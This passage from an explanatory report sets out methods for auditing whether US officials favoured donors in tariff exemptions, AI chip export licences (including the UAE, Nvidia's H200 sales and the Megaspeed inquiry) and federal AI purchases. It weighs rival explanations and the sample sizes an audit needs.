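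The last check is the closest to an ideal comparison because it compares firms that applied for the same kind of product. The match is still inexact, since a ten-digit customs code can cover many products, which officials could distinguish by size or material. Exemptions covered products rather than firms, so two firms with identical products would usually have ended up with the same benefit. Different decisions under one code therefore probably mean that the products differed. But for product differences alone to explain the link between party contributions and decisions, Democratic donors' products would have to be consistently less deserving in ways that the code and the official criteria miss. Nobody has shown why that would be so.

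Two other results are weaker than the main ones. Fotak and colleagues argue that contributions to influential senators mattered more, but only two of their four estimates for members of two powerful committees were statistically significant. They also found no evidence that gifts to Trump's 2017 inauguration improved a firm's chances. Such gifts resemble the ballroom donations more closely than committee contributions do, although a null result from Trump's first term may not apply to his second.

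### What investors expected

The study's event analysis measured abnormal returns over five days around each decision. Approvals raised the applicant's share price by about 0.55%, or $51 million for the median firm. Fotak and colleagues also split the approved applications from contributing firms by how far the firms' giving favoured Republicans. Share prices rose by about 2% in the less Republican half and did not rise in the other.

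This fits with investors already expecting Republican donors to win. It does not show why they expected it, since they would also have expected approvals for firms with better cases. The 2% figure comes from only 85 applications, and the average applicant filed about 19, so a handful of companies may account for it. If investors did expect Republican donors to win, refusals should have surprised them more and those donors should have lost more, but Fotak and colleagues found no clear pattern of that kind.

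### The steel and aluminium programme

Fotak and colleagues used the Commerce Department's steel and aluminium programme as a control, because they expected its inspector general to make favours less likely. Officials approved 89% of the 14,671 applications in this sample, and neither contributions nor lobbying made a significant difference to approval.

The steel result is weaker evidence that decisions were impartial than it appears to be. The weight on Republican contributions was 0.064, slightly higher than the 0.058 for the Chinese tariffs, and the weight on Democratic contributions was negative in both programmes. But the steel estimates are very imprecise, and the true Republican weight could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.6 to +0.7. Firms in the steel sample gave much less for their size, which left little variation from which to estimate an effect. The data are consistent with no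 favouritism, but also with as much favouritism per dollar as in the Chinese programme.

The Commerce Department's inspector general also found problems with the steel programme. *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence in the Section 232* (2019) examined more than 100 meetings and calls between officials and interested parties, and found no official record of what was said in any of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also licenses chip exports, changed one of its criteria within days of hearing from a company that objected to exemptions. Officials also reconsidered several approvals at an objector's request, though the inspector general had no evidence that they reversed any. A later audit, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent*, concluded that officials had refused some companies' requests based on incomplete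 and contradictory information.

The objectors were mostly domestic metal producers. Fotak and colleagues measured only the applicants' political spending, so their test could not have detected influence by the objectors. An audit of AI decisions would have the same limitation if it studied only the firms that made requests and not the rivals that opposed them.

### Studies that find little effect of money

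Other studies have found that money has little effect on policy, and Fotak and colleagues cite three of them. The best known is *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder. It argues that if contributions bought valuable decisions, companies would give far more than they do.

The tariff results make the puzzle worse. Fotak and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more in Republican contributions raised a firm's expected value by about $39 million, assuming that it filed the average number of applications. For a typical firm in the sample, that means about $44,000 more in contributions and a return of about $900 per dollar. It is hard to believe that most companies would have ignored such a return if it had been widely available. Legal limits are part of the explanation, because a company's committee could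 give a candidate only $5,000 per election. Fotak and colleagues also suggest that a company may be penalised for backing the losing party. The contributions may also be a sign of a broader relationship, including friendships and private meetings, that accounted for most of the effect. In that case, a company could not have obtained the same result simply by giving more money.

The second study, by Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi (1999), looked at American trade barriers other than tariffs in 1983. The pattern of protection fitted a theory in which contributions buy protection, but the estimates implied that the government gave contributions little weight compared with the general welfare. The third, *Protection for Free?* by Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), looked at tariffs that Congress suspended one product at a time. It found that spoken opposition from competing American firms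 made a suspension less likely, regardless of how much anyone spent on lobbying. This supports the information channel, because a firm's objection gives Congress information about who would lose from the suspension.

These findings conflict with the tariff study less than they seem to. A suspension bill had to pass Congress without a single objection, so any member of either party could block a favour. The Trade Representative's office answered to one president and handled each application separately. Favouritism is more likely where one side decides alone, as the executive branch does on chip exports and many AI contracts.

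### Lists of donors who later benefited

Journalists have compiled several lists of donors who did well under the second Trump administration. *Hundreds of Big Post-Election Donors Have Benefited From Trump's Return to Office*, a New York Times investigation (Yourish, Vogel and Smart, 2025), traced more than half a billion dollars to 346 donors who had each given at least $250,000 after the 2024 election to causes Trump favoured. At least 197 of them, or 57%, had benefited from the administration's actions or belonged to an industry that had. The reporters wrote that nobody could prove that a donation had led directly to favourable treatment. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston rejected the suggestion of special treatment and said that Trump's donors "should be celebrated, not attacked".

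Moore (2025) searched for benefits to more than 150 donors to the inauguration and the ballroom in *Trump's Corporate Favor Factory*, published by the news site Sludge. The Financial Times' *How dozens of Trump's donors have benefited from his second term* counts at least 30 donors who benefited, and who gave more than $116 million between them.

These lists are good records of ties and decisions, and some of the cases deserve investigation. But none of them shows how many similar companies benefited without giving. For example, Yourish and colleagues include oil, gas and coal companies, but Trump's repeal of environmental rules helped producers whether or not they gave. Moore lists Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, which gave to the inauguration before the government dropped a lawsuit against them over fraud on the payment service Zelle. The government also dropped that lawsuit against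 Wells Fargo, for which Moore mentions no gift.

Donors' past giving provides another rough comparison. Boeing and Lockheed Martin each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, but Yourish and colleagues point out that both gave the same amount to Joe Biden's, so those gifts look like routine giving by defence contractors. Lockheed's $10 million for the ballroom is a better starting point for an audit because it departs from that routine. The same sum from Palantir, which also won federal contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, is another good starting point. Palantir told a senator that it had neither sought nor received an offer of special consideration for the gift.

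An auditor could turn the Times list into a test by choosing 346 similar companies and people who gave nothing and applying the same definition of a benefit to them. The people who judge what counts as a benefit should not know who donated. If half of the non-donors had also benefited, the seven-point gap could be due to chance. If only 30% had, the gap would be far too large for chance to explain, and the auditor could start checking for confounders. Narrowing the definition to decisions that name a particular company, and so leaving out tax cuts and changes for a whole industry, would also help.

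### Tariff exemptions in 2025 and 2026

No study yet seems to have measured approval rates for the second Trump administration's tariff exemptions. According to the Cato Institute's summary of their work, Fotak and colleagues were still obtaining data on the few exemptions from the Biden years, so it is also unclear whether a Democratic administration behaved differently.

The newer exemptions are harder to study because many appeared as lists of products, with no public record of applications and refusals. ProPublica describes a tariff exemption for a plastic resin, given without a stated reason, that helped Reyes Holdings, a Coca-Cola bottler. The company's owners have given millions to Republican causes, and it had recently hired lobbyists close to the White House. ProPublica could not establish whether the lobbying played any part, and neither the company nor the White House commented.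 Some people in the industry said the administration had turned down other requests, but without a list of those requests nobody can compare the firms that made them with Reyes.

Other accounts assume that influence explains who gets favourable decisions. Reason's *These 4 Industries Successfully Lobbied Trump for Tariff Exemptions* treats the exemptions of April 2025 as a measure of which industries lobbied best. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, reports that lobbying firms earned more than $14.6 million from tariff lobbying, up from the previous record of $5.3 million in 2018. It also alleges that officials grant exemptions through personal connections. The spending shows that companies thought lobbying was worth trying.

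Tariff exemptions have also become more common. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, Trump exempted 38% of US imports from the tariffs he imposed under emergency powers. After the Supreme Court struck those down, he exempted more than 60% of imports from their replacement. With exemptions this common, finding a donor among the beneficiaries is unsurprising. An auditor could instead identify which companies import the products under each tariff code, then test whether officials exempted donors' products more often than similar ones. Products that remained subject to tariffs would serve as the comparison group in place of the missing refusals.

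### How many decisions an audit needs

A comparison of approval rates needs many decisions. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real gap of the chosen size four times in five.

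Suppose officials approve 14.6% of unconnected firms' applications and 18.6% of connected firms', a gap about as large as the effect of Republican contributions. The sum in brackets is 0.125 + 0.151 = 0.276, so n = 7.84 × 0.276 ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,350 applications in each group. If there are fewer connected applications, the auditor can compensate by including more unconnected ones, but would need about 740 connected applications even with unlimited unconnected ones.

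The formula assumes that each decision is independent, which is rarely true when one company files many applications. In the tariff study, about 360 firms filed 7,015 applications, an average of 19.4 each, and Fotak and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for this. If the decisions on one firm's applications have a correlation of just 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (19.4 − 1) × 0.1, or about 2.8.

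| Approval rates | Applications needed per group, if independent | Applications needed per group, at 19 per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6% and 18.6% | 1,350 | 3,850 |
| 14.6% and 24.6% | 240 | 690 |
| 14.6% and 34.6% | 70 | 200 |
| 14.6% and 54.6% | 19 | 50 |

An audit with too small a sample can still detect blatant favouritism, but it will usually miss modest favouritism, so a finding of "no significant difference" means very little. This seriously limits audits of chip export licences, because few companies apply. Pooling several years of decisions increases the sample but mixes decisions made by different officials under different rules, so the auditor should compare firms within each year before combining the results.

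## Auditing chip export decisions

Up to May 2026, the United States approved AI chip exports to China under only 21 licence applications, all for Nvidia or AMD products, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That is far too few to compare approval rates. Suppose one of these two companies gave money to a cause the president favoured and got better terms than the other. A permutation test could only reassign the gift to the other company, so the result would occur by chance half the time. An auditor has to study each decision closely instead.

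### How a chip gets an export licence

Whether a chip needs a licence depends on how powerful it is, where it is going and who will use it. The exporter applies to BIS and states the type and number of chips, their value, the buyer and the intended use. A 1995 executive order gives BIS nine days to pass the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval, refusal or conditions. If the departments disagree, a committee of their officials discusses the application, and the committee's chair, who is from Commerce, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of more senior officials, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The process should end within 90 days. Licences usually carry conditions, such as a ban on resale, and BIS agents can visit the buyer afterwards to check that the chips are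 still there.

In February 2026, House Oversight Democrats and colleagues wrote to the Commerce Department's acting inspector general about chip licences (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). Their letter treats it as regular practice for career staff, not political appointees, to make the final decision on each licence. But appeals go up to political appointees and the president, who may lawfully overrule the staff. A political decision is therefore a reason to find out what the staff recommended, but it does not show that anything irregular happened.

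Officials can also help a company without giving it a licence. They can change the rules so that it no longer needs one, or decline to pursue a suspected violation, and these decisions produce different records.

| Decision | Example | Main records | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Tencent | Application, departments' advice, conditions | Officials, and congressional committees that ask |
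| Change to the rules | Easier exports to the UAE | Published rule; internal memos | The public can read only the rule |
| Enforcement | The inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company | Investigators' emails, letters to prosecutors | Investigators, prosecutors and inspectors general |

Export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to invite public comment first, so a change may come with no earlier public record.

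### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration began restricting AI chip exports to China in 2022. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing requirements for the most advanced chips to the whole world. The Trump administration loosened the controls, then tightened some of them again after the Nvidia scandal of November 2026.

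| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The administration stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule and agrees to large chip sales to the UAE |
| August 2025 | Trump confirms a deal that lets Nvidia sell the H20, a weaker chip, in China |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences for the best chips |
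| July 2026 | BIS moves the UAE into its most trusted group of countries |
| November 2026 | A new rule requires licences for five more countries and restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad |

Some of these dates are ambiguous. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disputed whether the gap that BIS closed in May 2026 had ever existed. *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), a release from the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats, states that the administration promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule but had not done so more than a year later.

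BIS sometimes announces decisions that others have made. BIS said that the Treasury and the White House National Security Council had directed and written the November 2026 rule, so an auditor who studies only BIS's files on that rule could miss the people who shaped it.

The payments the government asked for are another complication. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified on 2 December 2026 that the administration had expected 15% of the company's H20 revenue from China. According to Bardella (2026), in *THE AGENDA*, a newsletter by a former adviser to a congressional oversight committee, Teter said that Nvidia considered such fees illegal and had paid nothing. He also said that Jensen Huang had discussed different percentages with Trump. The money would have gone to the Treasury, so it would not have been a private favour to an official. But the expected revenue gave the government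 a financial reason to approve sales, which should be considered as a rival explanation.

### Who can see the licence files

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes licence applications confidential, so a Freedom of Information request for them will normally fail. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can demand the applications, as Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, did in July 2026. The minority usually cannot publish the files it obtains, because the full committee must first decide that secrecy is contrary to the national interest, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in its summary *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

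The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (Public Law 119-34, August 2025) requires the Commerce Department to send two committees a yearly report on certain licence applications. For each application, the report lists the applicant, the item, its estimated value, the user and the user's location, the decision and the date of submission. It also includes the results of inspections. Congress could already request all of this information, but the law makes the reporting automatic. Only the overall statistics are exempt from confidentiality.

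The law covers only recipients that are in a Group D:5 country, meaning one under a US arms embargo, and that also appear on one of two BIS blacklists, the Entity List or the Military End-User List. The UAE is not in D:5, so the law does not apply to recipients there. According to a letter of 19 August 2026 from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), the UAE was in Groups D:3 and D:4 until July and then moved to A:5. The letter also describes D:3 and D:4 as groups under arms embargoes, which could make a reader think that the law applies, but the embargo group is D:5.

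Many of the H200 licences for China probably fall outside the law's reporting requirement too. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, which is not one of the two lists the law covers. Unless they are also on a BIS list, the yearly report can leave them out.

The first report was due by 19 August 2026, subject to funding. Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November do not show whether it was delivered, because they come from a BIS summary dated 11 May, three months before the deadline. The confidentiality rule does not prevent an auditor from asking either committee for the statistics.

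Congress may have fewer files to demand on exports to the UAE. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 5 August, Warren wrote that the July change lets American companies export certain items there without licence applications or documents about the items' use (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

### A method for a few cases

Political scientists call the close study of how a single decision came about "process tracing". An auditor of export decisions can do it in four steps.

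1. Build a dated chronology. For each event, record when it happened, when the deciding officials knew about it, and when the public did. An investment that no official had heard of cannot have swayed them. Mark each entry as documented, as resting on unnamed sources, or as the auditor's own inference.
2. Compare the staff's advice with the final decision. Leaders overrule their staff for good reasons as well as bad ones. It helps to know how often the same leaders did so in other cases, and whether anyone answered the staff's objections in writing.
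3. Find similar countries and companies, and see how officials treated them. Choose them by the features that official policy treats as important, such as the risk of smuggling, before looking at the results.
4. Write down what each rival explanation predicts. The useful predictions are those that only one explanation makes.

The third step can sometimes produce a probability. Suppose 20 countries were equally plausible candidates for easier access to chips, only one had invested in the president's family business, and officials chose that country alone. If they had chosen at random, the chance of picking that country would be 1 in 20. But officials do not choose at random, and a country rich enough to buy into the family business is probably also rich enough to matter for other reasons, so the other steps are still needed.

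### The UAE and World Liberty Financial

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons founded with the sons of Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. Four days before the January 2025 inauguration, a firm tied to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan agreed to buy 49% of it for $500 million. Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs G42, its leading AI company. *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's investigation of the deal, which relied on undisclosed corporate documents. Half of the money was due upfront, and as much as $187 million of that went to the Trump family. According to the Democrats' letter to the inspector general, $31 million went to entities affiliated with Witkoff, and two G42 executives took seats on World Liberty's five-member board.

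| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tahnoon's firm buys the stake | Corporate documents seen by the Journal; World Liberty confirms a deal |
| March 2025 | The UAE promises to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States | Public announcement |
| May 2025 | MGX, an investment firm that Tahnoon chairs, says it will use World Liberty's digital token for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance | Public announcement |
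| May 2025 | The administration agrees to chip sales to the UAE, reportedly 500,000 chips, with 100,000 for G42 | Agreement public; numbers from press reports |
| October 2025 | Officials approve some of Nvidia's sales to the UAE | Press report |
| January 2026 | The Journal reveals the stake | Public |
| February 2026 | The United States attacks Iran | Public |
| July 2026 | BIS moves the UAE to Group A:5 | Published rule |

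The Democrats' letter describes the May 2025 agreement as an approval of exports, but the press report the letter cites for actual Nvidia approvals dates from October. An auditor should examine the two separately, because different people handle a presidential agreement and a licence, and each produces different records.

The repayment explanation holds only if someone who influenced the decision knew of the money. The stake was secret until January 2026, and a World Liberty spokesman, David Wachsman, said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had any involvement in the deal, though they could still have known about it. The Binance investment was public, since MGX announced it shortly before the chip agreement. World Liberty would gain from that investment if its token works like most dollar-backed ones, whose issuers keep the interest on the reserves. At 4% a year, $2 billion in reserves would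 earn $80 million.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* reports that a person close to Witkoff said he took no part in the G42 negotiations but received briefings on them as envoy. If that is right, an official whose family stood to gain from Tahnoon's money knew about the talks as they happened. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty's representatives or the president's family. According to Kamlager-Dove's letter, he did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had.

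The Biden administration had declined to supply the chips because it feared they would reach China, and the intelligence agencies had raised concerns about G42's ties to the Chinese company Huawei. For the July 2026 change, Warren's letter cites a Politico report that career staff at Commerce warned that the chips could be diverted to China and that the administration overruled them. The warnings are not public. She asks for the department's risk analysis, which would show whether officials weighed the warnings or ignored them.

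**How officials treated similar countries.** Warren writes that the UAE is the only country in Group A:5 that belongs to none of the international agreements on export controls, and that it has not tried to join any. This is more informative than the timing, because officials departed from a standard that they had apparently applied to every other country in the group. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as the countries that need licences under the November 2026 rule. The UAE is not among them, although Warren describes it as a leading hub for the illicit diversion of controlled technology. But the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule during a smuggling scandal, so the contrast may reflect different authors and circumstances.

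Saudi Arabia is similar to the UAE in wealth and AI ambitions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each for the Emirati company G42 and for Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. The equal limits suggest that G42 received no special favour that month. But a Saudi-owned developer pays to use the Trump name on buildings, so Saudi Arabia also has business ties to the family. A better comparison would be a wealthy ally that wanted chips and had no such ties.

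The United States had ordinary reasons to sell chips to the UAE. The UAE had promised an enormous investment in the United States, and supporters of the sales argued that a refusal would push the Gulf states towards Huawei. A footnote in Warren's own letter cites a Journal article whose headline describes the UAE as "Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran". The war can help explain the July 2026 change, but not the May 2025 agreement, which came nine months before the attack on Iran.

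| Explanation | Prediction | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment for the investment | Better terms than similar countries without business ties; officials knew of the money | An exception to the A:5 standard; the Binance deal was public, but knowledge of the stake remains unproven |
| Reward for wartime support | Easing after the war began; similar treatment for other supporters | Fits July 2026 but not May 2025; treatment of other supporters not yet compared |
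| Investment and competition with Huawei | Similar deals for other rich buyers | Saudi Arabia received the same number of chips in November 2025 |
| General loosening | Easier access for many countries at once | Worldwide licensing ended in May 2025, but only the UAE's upgrade departed from the A:5 standard |

The White House denies any connection between the investment and the chips. Its counsel, David Warrington, said Trump "has no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities". Wachsman called the alleged link "100% false". Warren called the deal "corruption, plain and simple". The documents show a very large conflict of interest, since a foreign official bought into the president's family business and the official's own company then received chips. The claim that the money changed the decision is an inference. Robert Weissman, co-president of the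 advocacy group Public Citizen, accepted that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, and said there was no way to know.

### Nvidia's licences for China

The H200 decision is better documented. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used its power to publish licence information. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) states that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved and the replies of those involved.

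The figures come from BIS records, but they are easy to misread because they combine the two companies' chips and count approvals, which were marked "approved, not shipped" in the records on 11 May. Nvidia says its shipments were limited, legal and authorised, and that it has since stopped them. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, attributed the low sales to Beijing, which had not authorised imports.

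Officials approved 25.9% of the chips that companies requested. This percentage doesn't measure how strict the officials were, because a company that expects them to cut its request has a reason to ask for more. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, took it as a sign that officials were not approving everything, which is reasonable if companies asked only for what they expected to sell. It would be more useful to see which buyers officials refused, and why. BIS says it gave Congress information on refusals as well as approvals.

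The approved buyers include four companies on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), the search company Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total approved. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that companies on the list received over 30% of the chips "sent to China", but that percentage matches the approvals, and nobody has published shipment figures. Some buyers were added to the list only after officials had approved their licences, so the auditor should check each buyer against the list as it stood on the day of approval.

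Every application also rated the risk of diversion as "low". Identical ratings cannot help officials tell risky buyers from safe ones, so the auditor should find out who assigned them and on what evidence. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said that Nvidia's applications named two companies he suspects of being smuggling fronts, Maginfra and New Matrix. The New York Times reported that they had empty offices and links to companies under sanctions. Neither company replied to CNBC's requests for comment. Mast spoke of what it would mean "if BIS approved" sales to them, so his statement does not establish whether it did.

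The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026) indexes the main passages of Teter's testimony, which gives some idea of how officials and the company worked out the terms of the H200 sales. According to the index, Kessler shared draft security conditions with Teter, who warned that Chinese customers might object. The customers proposed changes and asked for Maginfra and New Matrix to be added as manufacturers. Under the information channel, this is normal, because a seller knows which conditions its customers will accept. It would be more worrying if officials had dropped a safeguard merely because a buyer disliked it. An auditor with access to the drafts could compare them line by line with the final conditions and record who asked for each change and the reason given.

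The approvals also covered AMD's MI325X, a chip equivalent to the H200, so the policy did not favour Nvidia over its main rival. This is only weak evidence against undue influence, because if Nvidia's gifts and access had won the change of policy, AMD could have benefited without doing anything. Nvidia also did not get everything it might have wanted, since its newer Blackwell chips remained off limits to Chinese buyers. That limited concession is consistent with either a policy judgement or a favour with political limits.

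To find out whether Trump overruled his staff on letting China have the H200, an auditor needs memos from before 8 December 2025, when he announced the policy. Advice that the departments gave later is of limited use for this because they were then reviewing particular buyers and conditions. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that the process took more than half a year and that approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny". The departments' written comments on individual applications would help show which account is more accurate.

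### The Megaspeed inquiry

Investigators suspected that Megaspeed was sending Nvidia chips to China. Auditors should determine whether Nvidia used its access to senior officials to interfere with the inquiry. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) gives the basic facts. Where facts are disputed, Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) separates allegations from the official record.

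| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens the inquiry | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive | Joint statement |
| August 2025 | Teter emails the investigators and says that Kessler gave him permission | Unnamed officials |
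| August 2025 | Staff decline to meet; Kessler tells them to handle the case "strictly by the book" | Unnamed official |
| June or October 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list | Joint statement gives June; Teter's testimony gives October |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce stops work and the Justice Department takes over | Transfer confirmed by the joint statement; date and reasons from unnamed sources |

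If Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June, it no longer supplied the company when Teter asked about it in August. If it did so in October, Megaspeed was still a permitted customer when he wrote, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in how the inquiry ended. Teter said under oath that he ordered the listing himself after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia inspect its sites in Malaysia. The October date therefore seems more credible, but Nvidia's internal record of the change would settle the question.

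Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes the New York Times report on the August email. Agents often talk to companies whose products are involved in a case, but current and former officials said these agents were alarmed that Teter cited their superior's permission. The officials said the case then moved to the Justice Department to protect it from any suggestion of outside interference. Teter has since confirmed part of this under oath. The committee's index records that he spoke to Kessler about the inquiry after Singapore's police questioned Megaspeed's chief executive, and that he passed on what he learned from BIS to Megaspeed's lawyer.

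Teter's motive is unclear, perhaps even to him. Huang has acknowledged an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials believe to be a Chinese spy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Teter was asked whether Huang wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her. He answered that one "must consider the possibility". Such a favour would explain why Nvidia made contact, but not why an official would help. Public Trust Tracker notes that no payment to an official is on record. Nvidia's ballroom gift belongs in the same chronology, but it cannot explain the permission Kessler had given by August, because the White House asked for the gift in October 2025.

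There are three possible explanations for the transfer, and each would leave different evidence. If Nvidia had got the inquiry stopped, one would expect signs of pressure on the investigators and a case that died, but the Justice Department is now conducting a criminal investigation. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department has also subpoenaed the company, though a subpoena to a witness is not an accusation. If officials moved the case to protect it, their letter to the Justice Department should mention the email. If the transfer was a routine handover, planning for it should have begun before August. The joint statement suggests a routine handover, since it places the transfer after the June inspection and does not mention Nvidia's contacts. One dated letter from Commerce to the Justice Department could probably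 distinguish the last two explanations.

Even a transfer made for good reasons may have helped Megaspeed by causing delay. Commerce could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List without waiting for prosecutors. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "Commerce has the pen", and Trump, defending Lutnick, said "He might have delayed it." To judge whether the delay was unusual, the auditor would measure how long BIS took to blacklist other companies after similar inspections. A Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had strictly followed procedure.

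### Other stalled cases and the inspector general

A broader allegation followed this unusual case, which alone could have been an accident. On 3 December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that Commerce investigators had taken cases to the FBI because of interference by their superiors. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the central claim, that dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. A former official, whom CBS did not name, said, "Cases died inside Commerce." Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026) reports that Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false".

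Favouritism is only one possible reason for stalled cases. An earlier CBS News report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), cites former officials who described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick. If disorganisation was the cause, the department would have neglected other export cases as well. The administration may also have wanted to avoid upsetting China during trade talks, in which case it would have slowed cases involving China regardless of who made the goods.

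The department's case files would let an auditor test whether Nvidia was favoured. Suppose that before 2025 investigators completed 60% of all export cases within a year, and that in 2025 the figure fell to 20% for Nvidia cases and 50% for the rest. Disorganisation could explain a fall of about 10 points in all cases, leaving 30 points specific to Nvidia. The auditor should then compare the Nvidia cases with only the other cases involving China. If the completion rate for those cases also fell to about 20%, the trade talks would be a better explanation than a favour to Nvidia.

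The Commerce Department's inspector general is well placed to audit chip export decisions. The office had already announced an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips when the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026) asked it to look further. Representative Zoe Lofgren asks, among other things, whether Secretary Lutnick told Kessler to intervene for Nvidia, and whether he gave non-public information about Nvidia to Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he ran before joining the government. She also asks whether presidential stock trades influenced enforcement. Her questions don't establish that any of this happened. She addressed them to Duane Townsend, a senior official who performs the inspector general's duties without holding the post. That may make it harder for him to investigate the secretary,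 but it does not reduce his legal access to the department's files.

The inspector general's access is limited to the Commerce Department, but both the UAE agreement and the H200 decision came from the White House. Teter told the House committees that his lawyer had received a White House instruction about privilege, the doctrine that lets a president keep some communications confidential. The inspector general could therefore establish what Commerce staff advised and whether Kessler or Lutnick pressured investigators, but still not learn why the president decided as he did.

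## Auditing government purchases of AI

Most federal contracts are public, unlike export licences, which are confidential. Anyone can look up the supplier, the price, the number of companies that made an offer and each later change to the terms. An auditor can compare how agencies treated different suppliers across thousands of purchases. But agencies have bought much of their AI in ways that leave less detailed records than ordinary contracts do.

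### How agencies buy AI

Federal law makes open competition the normal way for agencies to buy, though it allows several others. In an open competition, the agency publishes what it needs, any qualified company may make an offer, and officials choose by criteria they announced beforehand. Most of the records are on two websites. SAM.gov has the notices and documents that agencies publish about a purchase, and USAspending lists the awards and payments.

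| Route | How it works | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Competed contract | Companies make rival offers | The notice and usually the specification on SAM.gov; the winner, number of offers, sums and later changes on USAspending |
| Sole-source award | The agency negotiates with one company after explaining in writing why no other would do | Usually the written justification on SAM.gov; the reason for not competing on USAspending |
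| Other transaction agreement | An agency, most often the Pentagon, pays for a prototype outside the normal procurement rules | Press notices for large agreements; USAspending has historically left many out |
| Government-wide discount deal | The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, agrees a price and agencies then place orders | The announced price; the orders on USAspending, often under a reseller's name |

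An other transaction agreement for a prototype can lead to a much larger production contract for the same company without a new competition, if the agency chose the developer competitively and the prototype works. When agencies place orders under discount deals through a reseller, an auditor who searches USAspending for "OpenAI" will miss them.

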